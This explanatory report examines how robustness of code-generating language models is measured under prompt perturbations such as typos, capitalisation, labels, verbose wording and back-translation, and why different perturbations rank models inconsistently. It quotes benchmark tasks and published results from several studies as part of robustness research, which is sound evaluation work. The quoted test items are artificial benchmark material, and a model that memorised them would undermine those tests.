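# Why adversarial attacks can rank code-generating language models inconsistently

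## How is the robustness of a code-generating model measured?

A code-generating language model writes code from a description of a programming task, sometimes together with part of a program. The model is robust to the extent that it keeps writing correct code when its input changes but the task does not. This matters in everyday use because two programmers who want the same function will rarely describe it in the same words. It also matters for security because somebody may alter the input on purpose. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) calls robustness to ordinary variation "operational" and robustness to a deliberate attacker "adversarial".

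Researchers test both in much the same way. They take a set of tasks, alter each prompt (the text the model receives), ask the model for a program again and count how many programs still work. Such an alteration is called a perturbation, and it is meaning-preserving if it doesn't change which programs are correct. An attack is a procedure that produces perturbations to make a model fail. Researchers often rank models by the results, but a model that ranks near the top under one attack can rank near the bottom under another.

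### One task, asked twice

Many of the tasks come from two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, which has 164 handwritten problems. Each problem has a function signature (the function's name and inputs), a docstring (a short description of what the function should do) and on average 7.7 unit tests, which run the function on chosen inputs and check the results. MBPP is a larger collection of similar problems. Chen and colleagues preferred running tests to comparing a program's text with a reference solution, because very different programs can do the same job. In their data, wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did.

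Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, show what happens to one such task. The docstring of a function named `test_distinct` asks the programmer "to determine whether all the numbers are different from each other are not" (the slip at the end is in the original). Examples underneath make the request precise: the lists `[1,5,7,9]` and `[1,2,3]` should give True, and `[2,4,5,5,7,9]` should give False. InCoder-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, finished the function with one line:

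`return len(set(data)) == len(data)`

A Python set discards duplicates, so for `[2,4,5,5,7,9]` the set has five members and the list has six. Because the lengths differ, the function correctly returns False.

Wang and colleagues then ran the docstring through machine translation into German and back. The request was now "to see if all numbers differ from each other", with the same signature and the same examples. InCoder-6B wrote:

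`return len(set(data)) != len(data)`

The new function returns True exactly when the list contains a duplicate, so it gets every input wrong. If anything, the second wording is clearer than the first, and the examples still contradict the function's output.

A count of passed tests depends on which tests are used. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that an extended set of tests for HumanEval lowered almost every model's score, by up to 19.3% when a model gets one attempt per task. A robustness test has the same weakness. If a perturbation causes a model to write code that mishandles a rare case that no test covers, the perturbation appears harmless.

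### Where the change goes

*Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) classifies perturbations by the part of the input they change (task description, existing code or comments) and the size of the unit they change (character, word, or sentence or statement). Comments have no effect when a program runs, but they are part of the model's input. Wang and colleagues treat function names as a separate target. Their perturbations fit the combined scheme roughly as follows.

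| Part of the input | Character | Word or name | Sentence or program structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | "at least" becomes "ar leasy" | "string" becomes "chain" | German and back |
| Function name | `find_char_long` becomes `finf_char_long` | `find_char_long` becomes `discover_char_long` | – |
| Existing code | spaces become tabs | a variable becomes `VAR_0` | a for-loop becomes a while-loop |

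Perturbations of code are easier to check than perturbations of English. Anyone can verify that `a<b` and `b>a` mean the same thing, or that a loop with zero repetitions does nothing, but no such check exists for a docstring. After synonym replacement, one docstring in *ReCode* describes words "which equal at least 4 character long in a chain", and its meaning is unclear. Wang and colleagues used a parser to find function, variable and type names in the docstrings and kept those names unchanged. They also showed pairs of original and perturbed items to five annotators with Python experience. A majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of the pairs, so the task may have changed slightly in the other 10%.

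### Fixed rewrites, random rewrites and searches

The simplest attack applies the same rewrite to every prompt. *EVALOOOP* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses three such rewrites on MBPP Plus, a version of MBPP with more tests. One puts the whole prompt in capital letters, another adds labels such as "Task:" and "Test Case:", and the third wraps the request in wordy instructions about edge cases and good practice. Every model receives identical text, and one run per task is enough to get a score.

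Other perturbations are random. The typo generator in *ReCode* replaces each character of a docstring, with probability 0.05, by a similar one, so each run yields a different prompt. A model may solve a task with one set of typos and fail with another. Researchers therefore generate several versions of each task and need a rule for combining the results.

A search uses the model's own responses to decide what to try or when to stop. Paul and colleagues generate many variants of a task description, sort them by their distance from the original, and test the model on the nearest variant first, then the next, until it fails. If it never fails, they generate more variants and carry on. Their score is a distance instead of a share of tasks. For a task $t$ and a model $M$ it is

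$$\Delta(t,M)=\min\{\lVert x,t\rVert : M \text{ fails on } x\},$$

where $x$ runs over the variants and $\lVert x,t\rVert$ is the distance between variant and original. They average this over all tasks, and a larger average means a more robust model. (They report a companion figure too, the largest distance the model reaches safely, because variants of a text are not packed densely and there can be a gap between the last success and the first failure.) A searcher does not need to see inside the model. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) describes an attacker who can only submit prompts and read the answers, which is already enough to hunt for harmful variations.

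Papers call all of these procedures "attacks". Fang and colleagues use "adversarial attack" for putting a prompt in capitals. Liu and colleagues use the same term for the perturbations in *ReCode*, although Wang and colleagues explicitly excluded attacks that need feedback from the model, arguing that these take more computation and that their output is hard to keep natural. The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines an adversarial perturbation as a minor modification designed to mislead the model. Capital letters fit that definition poorly. The difference between a fixed rewrite and a search that uses model feedback affects rankings, because a fixed rewrite compares models on the same text, whereas a search may end on a different text for each model.

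### The scores

Suppose a test has $N$ tasks. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the model's single answer to the original prompt of task $i$ passes all the tests, and 0 if it does not. Let $b_i$ be the same for the perturbed prompt. The share of tasks that a model solves with a single answer is its pass@1, which gives two figures:

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i \qquad \text{attacked accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i b_i$$

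Three further scores compare the two runs:

$$\text{drop}=\text{clean accuracy}-\text{attacked accuracy}$$

$$\text{relative drop}=\frac{\text{drop}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\sum_i a_i(1-b_i)}{\sum_i a_i}$$

The drop is in percentage points. The attack success rate is the share of tasks solved before the attack that the model fails afterwards.

Relative drop and attack success rate can differ for the same model and attack. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks. After the attack, it fails 12 of those 60 but solves 5 tasks it had previously failed. Its accuracy falls to 53%, so the drop is 7 points and the relative drop is 7/60, or about 12%. The attack success rate is 12/60, or 20%. The five newly solved tasks reduce the drop but don't affect the attack success rate.

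With several perturbed versions of each task, researchers can also ask how often the model gets all of them right. If there are $m$ versions and $b_{ij}$ is the result on version $j$ of task $i$, then

$$\text{worst-case accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i b_{i1}\,b_{i2}\cdots b_{im}.$$

The product is 1 only if every factor is 1. The separate attacked accuracies don't determine the worst-case accuracy. A model that solves 53 of 100 tasks under each of two perturbations might solve the same 53 both times, for a worst-case accuracy of 53%, or two sets with only 6 tasks in common, for 6%. Adding versions can lower the worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many versions were used.

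Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, and researchers sometimes allow a model several attempts. Chen and colleagues defined pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. They generate $n$ answers per task, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average over tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

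The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. For $k=1$, the expression in brackets equals $c/n$, the share of correct answers.

### How ReCode combines them

The usual test design for code generation goes back to *ReCode* (ACL 2023), which Wang and colleagues presented as the first robustness benchmark for code generation. It has more than 30 perturbations of docstrings, function names, code syntax and code format. Liu and colleagues later replicated it and reused its scores on newer models.

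For each prompt and each type of perturbation, Wang and colleagues create $s$ perturbed versions. Their main experiments use $s=5$ as a compromise, since more versions expose more failures but take proportionally more compute. They set each model to give its most probable answer, which removes the randomness of sampling. For perturbations of existing code, they first add half of the reference solution to the prompt so that there is some code to perturb. The added code raises clean accuracy considerably, so a drop under code perturbations starts from a different baseline than a drop under docstring perturbations.

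Robust Pass is their worst-case accuracy, extended to several attempts. For a task $x$ with perturbed versions $x_1,\dots,x_s$, the model produces $n$ answers to each version. Let $rc_s(x)$ be the number of indices $i$, from 1 to $n$, for which the $i$-th answers to all $s$ versions are correct. Write $q(c)$ for the expression in brackets in the pass@k formula, the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ include at least one of the $c$ that count. Averaged over the $N$ tasks,

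$$\text{RP}_s\text{@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x q\big(rc_s(x)\big).$$

This is the pass@k formula with a stricter idea of what counts as correct. The original prompt plays no part in it.

Robust Drop compares that figure with ordinary pass@k on the original prompts:

$$\text{RD}_s\text{@}k=\frac{\text{Pass@}k-\text{RP}_s\text{@}k}{\text{Pass@}k}$$

The name Robust Drop can mislead. The metric is the relative drop to the worst case over $s$ versions, so it is normally much larger than a drop in percentage points from a single rewrite.

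Robust Relative counts changes in both directions, because Wang and colleagues regard a model that fails the original prompt and solves a perturbed one as unstable too. With one answer per prompt the formula, as Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation by one of the co-authors, reprints it, is

$$\text{RR}_s\text{@}1=\frac{RC_s^{[+]}+RC_s^{[-]}}{N}.$$

Here $RC_s^{[-]}$ is the number of tasks that the model solves on the original prompt and fails on at least one perturbed version, and $RC_s^{[+]}$ is the number that it fails on the original prompt and solves on at least one perturbed version. For several attempts, with $rc_s^{[-]}(x)$ and $rc_s^{[+]}(x)$ as the corresponding counts among the $n$ answers to a single task, and $q$ as in Robust Pass, the score becomes

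$$\text{RR}_s\text{@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\Big(q\big(rc_s^{[-]}(x)\big)+q\big(rc_s^{[+]}(x)\big)\Big).$$

Above $k=1$ this is a sum of two probabilities and can exceed 100%.

Results for CodeGen-16B-mono, a code model from Salesforce, show how the three scores are related. The model solved 50 of the 164 HumanEval tasks (30.5%). To count as robust to docstring changes on a task, it had to solve all five versions under each of ten perturbation types. Three of the types always produce the same prompt for a given task, so there were at most 38 different prompts per task. The model met this standard on 21 tasks (12.8%), so its Robust Drop is (50 − 21)/50, or 58%. Its Robust Relative was 35.4%, or 58 tasks. Since the model had only 50 correct answers to lose, some of those 58 must be wrong answers that became right under at least one perturbation. Wang and colleagues advise reporting all three scores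 because a good value on one does not guarantee a good value on the others.

### Comparing two rankings

Take four invented models, each with a clean accuracy of 80%. One attack adds typos to the prompts and another makes them wordy.

| Model | Attacked accuracy, typos | Rank | Attacked accuracy, wordy prompts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 1 | 52% | 4 |
| B | 74% | 2 | 77% | 1 |
| C | 70% | 3 | 73% | 2 |
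| D | 61% | 4 | 69% | 3 |

Because clean accuracy is equal, drop and relative drop would give these same two rankings. A rank correlation says how far the rankings agree, on a scale from 1 (identical) to −1 (exactly reversed). Spearman's coefficient uses the difference $d_i$ between each model's two ranks. For $n$ models without ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The differences are 3 for A and 1 for each of the others. Their squares add up to 12, and $\rho = 1-72/60=-0.2$.

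Kendall's coefficient looks at pairs of models instead. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{same}-\text{opposite}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Four models make six pairs. The rankings disagree on the three pairs that include A and agree on the other three, so $\tau=0$. Spearman's coefficient is lower because it squares the differences in rank, which gives A's fall from first to last a large weight. If A and B had only swapped places, and C and D had done the same, $\rho$ would be 0.6 and $\tau$ about 0.33.

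By both coefficients, the rankings are nearly unrelated, even though B, C and D keep their order and all the disagreement comes from a single model. Four models also have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly by chance once in 24 times.

Suppose someone must choose between A and B, where A leads by 4 points on prompts with typos and B leads by 25 on wordy prompts. A may really handle typos well and long instructions badly, in which case the rankings measure different things and do not contradict each other. But the 4-point lead might also disappear in a second run, or A might have written correct programs for the wordy prompts that the testing software failed to extract from its longer replies. The sensible choice of model depends on which explanation is right, but the coefficients are the same in every case.

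## Do different attacks favour different models?

In *EVALOOOP*, Fang and colleagues report that two real models switch rank depending on the attack, much as A and B do. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, scores almost as well when its prompts are in capital letters, but drops 21.7 points when they are wordy. A smaller open model, deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5, does well with wordy prompts and very badly with capitals. Fang and colleagues tested 13 models in all, and argue from the results that attacks are a poor basis for comparing models and that a test without external attacks would be fairer. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the experiment includes none from 2026.

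### Three rewrites of one prompt

Each prompt in this experiment contains a short request and one test that the function must pass. In the example below, the function must return 4 and 5 when given the inputs (3, 4, 5, 6) and (5, 7, 4, 10).

| Attack | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | Write a function to find the shared elements from the given two lists. *(test)* |
| Upper case | WRITE A FUNCTION TO FIND THE SHARED ELEMENTS FROM THE GIVEN TWO LISTS. *(test)* |
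| Labels | Task: *(request)* Test Case: *(test)* |
| Verbose instructions | Please implement the following Python function according to the detailed specification provided below. Function Requirement: *(request)* Your implementation must satisfy the following test case: *(test)* Please ensure your function handles all edge cases and follows Python best practices. |

Fang and colleagues say the first rewrite puts the entire prompt in capitals, but their example leaves the test unchanged. This matters because Python treats `similar_elements` and `SIMILAR_ELEMENTS` as different names, and only the test shows the model how to spell the function's name.

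They credit the three attacks to Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), whose *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* studies how much a prompt's formatting affects a model's accuracy. The formats in that study differ far less from one another than the three attacks do. Sclar and colleagues treat a prompt as a series of fields, such as `Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>`, each with a label, a separator and a slot for the text. They vary the separators, the spacing, the numbering of list items and the capitalisation of the labels. Two formats count as equivalent only if their labels have the same wording. This rule doesn't cover a request written in capitals or labels added to a prompt that had none.

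The difference hardly matters for those two rewrites, since any programmer would recognise the same task. The verbose rewrite is less clear-cut because it contains new instructions. A model that takes "all edge cases" literally might add checks that the plain request didn't call for, which could make it fail tests it would otherwise pass.

### Thirteen models under three attacks

The table gives each model's pass@1 on MBPP Plus as a percentage, with the change from its score on the original prompt in brackets. The rows run from the highest clean accuracy to the lowest.

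| Model | Original | Upper case | Labels | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81.8 | 81.8 (0.0) | 81.0 (−0.8) | 79.4 (−2.4) |
| o3-mini | 81.5 | 80.4 (−1.1) | 80.7 (−0.8) | 81.8 (+0.3) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | 78.9 | 79.6 (+0.7) | 79.1 (+0.2) | 78.8 (−0.1) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 76.9 | 76.7 (−0.2) | 76.5 (−0.4) | 77.3 (+0.4) |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.7 | 77.5 (+0.8) | 77.5 (+0.8) | 74.3 (−2.4) |
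| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 75.4 (−1.3) | 76.7 (0.0) | 75.9 (−0.8) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 76.2 | 75.9 (−0.3) | 75.1 (−1.1) | 54.5 (−21.7) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite-Instruct | 71.3 | 72.2 (+0.9) | 72.2 (+0.9) | 70.4 (−0.9) |
| OpenCoder-8B-Instruct | 70.3 | 68.3 (−2.0) | 69.8 (−0.5) | 69.3 (−1.0) |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | 69.8 | 70.4 (+0.6) | 69.8 (0.0) | 70.6 (+0.8) |
| deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 | 64.6 | 29.1 (−35.5) | 1.1 (−63.5) | 63.8 (−0.8) |
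| Codestral-22B-v0.1 | 60.7 | 64.8 (+4.1) | 70.6 (+9.9) | 66.9 (+6.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.6 | 46.8 (−11.8) | 45.8 (−12.8) | 36.0 (−22.6) |

On the original prompts, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct leads deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 by 11.6 points. Capitals widen the lead to 46.8 points and labels widen it to 74, but with verbose instructions deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 is 9.3 points ahead. The reversal holds for all three scores. Under verbose instructions, deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 has the higher attacked accuracy, the smaller drop (0.8 points against 21.7) and the smaller relative drop (about 1% against 28%). It does worse on all three under the other two attacks.

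The 1.1% is low enough to raise doubts about the measurement as well as the model, but the 35.5-point drop under capitals would produce the reversal without it.

Fang and colleagues call this a paradox and ask which of the two models is more robust. The answer depends on which prompts the model will get. For a company that wraps every request in a long standard template, the last column matters far more than the other two. Such a company also has better options, since o3-mini and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 beat both models in every column.

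All three attacks improved the score of Codestral-22B-v0.1. Adding the labels "Task:" and "Test Case:", which reduced deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 to almost nothing, raised Codestral from 60.7% to 70.6%. Fang and colleagues had also seen scores rise under attack in an earlier study. The original prompt is just the wording that the benchmark's makers chose. If they had chosen the labelled version and an attack had removed the labels, Codestral would show a drop of 9.9 points and deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 a gain of 63.5. When the models are ranked from smallest drop to largest, Codestral comes first under all three attacks, although its clean accuracy is the second lowest in the table.

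For nine of the 13 models, no attack changed the score by more than 2.4 points. Of the 39 attacked scores in the table, 13 are higher than the model's clean score and three equal it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the only model whose score fell sharply under every attack.

Fang and colleagues conclude that attacks have little effect on modern models that have gone through post-training (further training, after the initial phase, to follow instructions or solve problems). They also conclude that attacks are biased, because different ones favour different models. These conclusions are in tension, because attacks cannot favour one model over another where they have no effect. The evidence of bias therefore has to come from the few models to which the first conclusion doesn't apply.

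Post-training is also a weak explanation, because all 13 models had it, including the three that lost more than 20 points under at least one attack. Small size alone cannot explain the losses either. OpenCoder-8B-Instruct and CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat are about as small as the two weakest performers under attack, but their scores hardly changed.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that strong models resist these rewrites better than they resist rewording in general. Fang and colleagues collected rewordings that models had produced while describing code and tried them on 30 high-performing models, several of which also appear in the table. On MBPP task 165, 18 of the 30 solved the original and failed the reworded version, and none did the reverse. This task was hand-picked from those that at least five models had failed in an earlier round, so the result shows how much damage a well-chosen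 rewording can do but is weak evidence about a typical one.

### How far do the rankings agree?

Fang and colleagues give no rank correlations for their table, so the Spearman coefficients and pair counts below were calculated for this report from the published scores. Tied models share the average of their ranks.

| Attacks compared | Models ranked by drop | Models ranked by attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
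| Upper case and labels | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Upper case and verbose | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Labels and verbose | 0.45 | 0.85 |

Both columns of coefficients come from the same 52 numbers. The first suggests that verbose instructions test something largely different from capitals and labels, but the second suggests that all three attacks rank the models in much the same order.

The gap arises because attacked accuracy is clean accuracy minus the drop. Clean accuracy in the table spans more than 23 points, from 58.6% to 81.8%. For nine of the models the drop is at most 2.4 points, which is rarely enough to move a model past its neighbours, so ranking by attacked accuracy gives mostly the same order as ranking by clean accuracy. The coefficients between clean and attacked accuracy are 0.96 for capitals, 0.94 for labels and 0.89 for verbose instructions, so clean accuracy alone predicts these "robustness"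 rankings rather well. The same three models, o4-mini, o3-mini and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, take the top three places in every column.

So the coefficients are high mainly because models that write better programs from the original prompts usually also do so from altered ones. That may be all somebody choosing a model needs to know. But if robustness means how little a model's accuracy depends on the wording, the high coefficients are weak evidence that different attacks rank models similarly by robustness.

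The low coefficients are just as easy to over-read. Leaving out the two models in the central reversal changes them little, with the values by drop becoming 0.86, 0.39 and 0.42. Most of the disagreement comes from models whose scores barely changed. GPT-4.1 is third by drop under capitals, where it gains 0.8 points, and shares tenth place under verbose instructions, where it loses 2.4. It falls seven and a half places on a difference of 3.2 points, while deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 climbs six and a half places between the same two attacks on a difference of 34.7 points. Spearman's coefficient uses only places, so GPT-4.1 counts for slightly more. Whether differences as small as GPT-4.1's exceed noise is a separate problem. With only 13 models, coefficients of 0.34 and 0.45 are too imprecise to distinguish no relationship from a fairly close one.

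Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and 27 of these change order between capitals and verbose instructions when ranked by drop. Across all three attacks, only two pairs have reversals in which each model beats the other by at least two points under some attack. One is the pair that Fang and colleagues describe, and the other is deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In both pairs, each model beats the other by more than 20 points under some attack, but the two pairs have one model in common.

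By attacked accuracy, six pairs meet the two-point standard, even though the coefficients are much closer to 1. Five of the six involve Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Under capitals and labels, it is comfortably ahead of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite-Instruct, OpenCoder-8B-Instruct, CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat and Codestral, but under verbose instructions it is more than 12 points behind each of them. By drop, it never leads any of these four by two points. A buyer who relied on the coefficient of 0.84 or 0.85 and tested only with capitals could still choose a model that does badly on long prompts.

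### Earlier forms of the argument

In an earlier version of *EVALOOOP*, which covered 16 models, Fang and colleagues wrote that different attacks might "favor" different models and so lead to contradictory conclusions about robustness. To show that wording matters, they cited earlier work on single systems, including a finding that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote inconsistent code for equivalent prompts in 46% of cases. The 13-model table is much better evidence that model rankings change between attacks, because results for a single system cannot show a change in ranking.

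In an earlier study, *Smaller = Weaker?*, the same group (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly identical models by testing each one before and after quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. They tested models from four families, ranging from 350 million to 33 billion parameters, and attacked the prompts with random capitals, synonyms, and translation into German and back. The quantized version was more robust in 51.59% of these experiments and the full-precision version in 42.86%.

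In one case, the round trip through German changed a single word of the request, from "given" to "specified". The task was to count the lists inside a list. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B at full precision had solved it by checking the type of each element, but after the change it returned the length of the outer list, which counts everything in it. The quantized copy wrote the same correct function both times. So even two copies of one model can respond differently to an attack, and neither is reliably more robust. The percentages combine results from many models and three attacks, so they don't show how often the winner changed because of the attack alone.

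Sclar and colleagues measured how often changing the prompt format reverses which of two models scores higher. They used 53 tasks in which the model classifies a text or picks one of several given answers. When one model beat the other by at least two points with one format, the probability that it would lose by at least two points with a different format was 14.1% for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, and 14.0% for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B. Both opposing results were statistically significant on 1,000 examples in 76% of the reversals between the first pair and 47% of those between the second, so chance is an unlikely explanation for many of the reversals.

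These models are from 2023, and the tasks involve no programming. But the formats differed only in details such as separators and spacing, much smaller changes than a page of capitals or a paragraph of extra instructions. Sclar and colleagues also compared plain accuracy, the kind of score that makes the rankings of the 13 code models look most stable.

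## How often do robustness rankings change in other studies?

The 13 models in *EVALOOOP* kept much the same order by attacked accuracy under all three rewrites, but their order by accuracy lost changed considerably. Three other studies publish figures that allow the same comparison on programming tasks, and each shows the same pattern. A perturbation seldom changes the ranking by tasks solved, beyond swapping two models that started with nearly equal scores, but the ranking by accuracy lost often changes, sometimes by a lot.

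### Rewording a single prompt

The oldest evidence comes from *ReCode*, which compared several sizes of CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J in 2022. CodeGen was more robust than the other two families, and changes to the syntax of existing code did the most harm. The syntax result may not be directly comparable with the others, because the prompts with altered code had a different baseline. All these models were weak by later standards.

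In 2025, Liu and colleagues added CodeLlama and Llama 3 to the comparison. They tested six models of up to about eight billion parameters on HumanEval and MBPP, using 28 perturbations from *ReCode* and six from OpenAttack, a toolkit of attacks on ordinary text. Changing words did the most damage, changing whole sentences or statements did the least, and changing characters had mixed effects.

The tools may partly explain that result. Liu and colleagues read a sample of the altered tasks and found that *ReCode* mostly preserved the meaning but OpenAttack sometimes damaged it. One OpenAttack method replaced the letter "e" with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same. Five of the six OpenAttack methods change words or both words and characters, one changes only characters, and none works on sentences. The sentence-level group therefore contained none of the OpenAttack changes that damaged meaning.

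Liu and colleagues also report that Llama 3, a general model, was more robust than CodeLlama, a model specialised for code, in some tests. Models specialised in one programming language did better than multi-language models in some settings but not all. So the order of models depended on the perturbation. But Liu and colleagues compare models first by worst-case accuracy, and look at the relative drop only when two models are about equal, so a model can rank higher simply because it is better at programming.

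In *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether public leaderboards for code models can be trusted, given that a benchmark describes each problem in only one way. (They are a different Wang and Li from those who wrote *ReCode*.) One of their examples is a HumanEval problem that asks for all prefixes of a string, from shortest to longest. Adding the words "Avoid the empty string" to the prompt raised the number of correct programs from three in ten to six in ten, even though the example in the original prompt already showed a list without the empty string.

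They made 12,834 variants of the HumanEval prompts with ten kinds of change. Six of these put typos or synonyms into function names, variable names and descriptions. For two more, GPT-4o paraphrased the description or tried to make it more accurate. The last two added examples or removed them all. Five models then wrote ten programs for every variant. The table gives pass@1 as a percentage for three of the ten changes, with the difference from the original prompt in brackets.

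| Model | Original | Typos in variable names | Paraphrased description | Examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (6.7B) | 68.0 | 68.9 (+0.9) | 60.1 (−7.9) | 56.3 (−11.7) |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 57.6 | 58.5 (+1.0) | 54.1 (−3.4) | 54.9 (−2.6) |
| CodeLlama (7B) | 22.0 | 20.0 (−2.0) | 19.0 (−3.0) | 18.8 (−3.2) |
| CodeGen (7B) | 21.8 | 20.4 (−1.4) | 19.3 (−2.5) | 20.2 (−1.6) |
| InCoder (7B) | 7.9 | 7.0 (−0.9) | 6.3 (−1.5) | 7.2 (−0.7) |

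When the models are ranked by attacked accuracy, only CodeLlama and CodeGen ever change places. They start 0.2 points apart, and CodeGen moves ahead under seven of the ten changes, by at most 1.3 points.

The order by drop is less consistent. With typos in the variable names, DeepSeek's accuracy rises slightly and CodeGen's falls slightly. Without the examples, DeepSeek loses 11.7 points and CodeGen loses 1.6. CodeGen had far fewer correct answers to lose, but DeepSeek's relative drop is also larger, at 17% compared with 7%. Spearman's coefficient between the five models' rankings under these two changes is exactly 1 by attacked accuracy and −0.1 by drop.

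Removing the examples may not be a meaning-preserving perturbation, since an example can clarify something that the description leaves ambiguous. DeepSeek may have been using the examples well while CodeGen was not, in which case DeepSeek's large drop partly reflects a strength.

Wang and colleagues themselves emphasise a different reversal. They compare models by best-case score, the highest pass@1 a model reaches with any of a set of variants, and report that CodeGen overtakes CodeLlama, averaging 26.23 against 25.99. But the ten best-case values for CodeLlama in their table average 27.7, which would keep it ahead.

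The problem seems to come from one set of results. According to the table, GPT-4o's more accurate descriptions raised CodeLlama's pass@1 from 22.0% to 41.65%, an average gain of 19.65 points, while no other model improved. The same table puts the average size of the change per prompt, whether gain or loss, at 11.18 points. An average gain cannot exceed the average size of the changes, so at least one of the two figures is wrong. The argument about leaderboards rests partly on the reversal between these two models, which is too unreliable to support it.

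### A change of order in 63% of cases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) ranked six open models by accuracy before and after a perturbation. A single perturbation changed the order in 63% of cases. The models were three sizes of Qwen 3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. The 15 perturbations included typos, deleted words, paraphrases, and strings of spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

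Hardly any of this evidence concerns code. Six of the eight benchmarks in the study are multiple-choice tests of knowledge or reasoning, and a seventh, GSM8K, consists of math word problems. HumanEval is the only programming benchmark, and the published results on it cover just two models. Romanou and colleagues don't name the tasks behind the 63%, but their rank correlations suggest there were seven. With six models and no ties, Spearman's coefficient can take only a limited set of values, and all 30 published averages fit a mean over seven tasks, but they don't fit a mean over six or eight. At most one of those seven can have been a coding task.

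The 63% also counts any change in ranking, even a single swap between neighbours in a list of six models, which lowers Spearman's coefficient only from 1 to 0.94. When the prompts contained no worked examples, the average coefficient was between 0.80 and 0.91 for 13 of the 15 perturbations. Rankings changed more for the other two, added quotation marks (0.67) and added line breaks (0.63).

Rankings on a single benchmark are less stable than rankings on several benchmarks together. When each model's accuracy is averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the order changes under only six of the 15 perturbations, each time by a single swap between adjacent models. Four of these swaps are between the two large Llama models, which were 1.7 points apart on the original prompts.

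The drops on the same benchmarks vary much more. Quotation marks around the prompt lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by 16.5 points and that of the 32-billion-parameter model by 4.6. Spaces in the same positions left the smaller model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the larger model's by 5.4 points. The robustness ranking of the two models therefore reverses between two perturbations that a reader would barely tell apart.

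For code, the available figures are these, again as pass@1 on HumanEval.

| Perturbation | Llama 3.3 (70B) | Qwen 3 (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.56 | 37.20 |
| Changes to words and spacing | 1.83 (−45.73) | 0.92 (−36.28) |
| Characters around the prompt | 36.79 (−10.77) | 30.69 (−6.51) |
| Added context | 40.19 (−7.37) | 17.75 (−19.45) |

Llama stays ahead in every row. Judged by drop, Qwen looks more robust in the second and third rows. Llama looks more robust in the fourth, where the additions include a persona for the model to adopt or an emotional appeal.

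The second row is nearly useless for comparing the models because both fell almost to zero, so their drops are close to their clean accuracies. Both copied the damage into their programs, writing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which Python cannot run. Such a change also may not preserve the meaning of a programming prompt, because a space in the middle of a name can break Python code even when a reader still understands the word. Romanou and colleagues checked with human annotators and a language model that their riskier perturbations left the questions answerable, but only on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, not on HumanEval. That leaves the last two rows, where the reversal also holds for relative drops.

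The GSM8K results show why a ranking by accuracy on the original problems may not hold under perturbation. Qwen leads Llama by 11 points on the original problems, but Llama leads under all three groups of perturbations, very slightly for changes to words and by almost 29 points for characters around the prompt. The comparison gives no reason to think that code tasks avoid reversals this large, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct had several such reversals under the verbose instructions in the 13-model experiment.

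### Rewriting a whole repository

In all these tests, a model gives one answer to one prompt. A coding agent works over many steps through a scaffold, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, tested such agents on repairs to real software. They left the request unchanged and rewrote the code that the agent had to repair.

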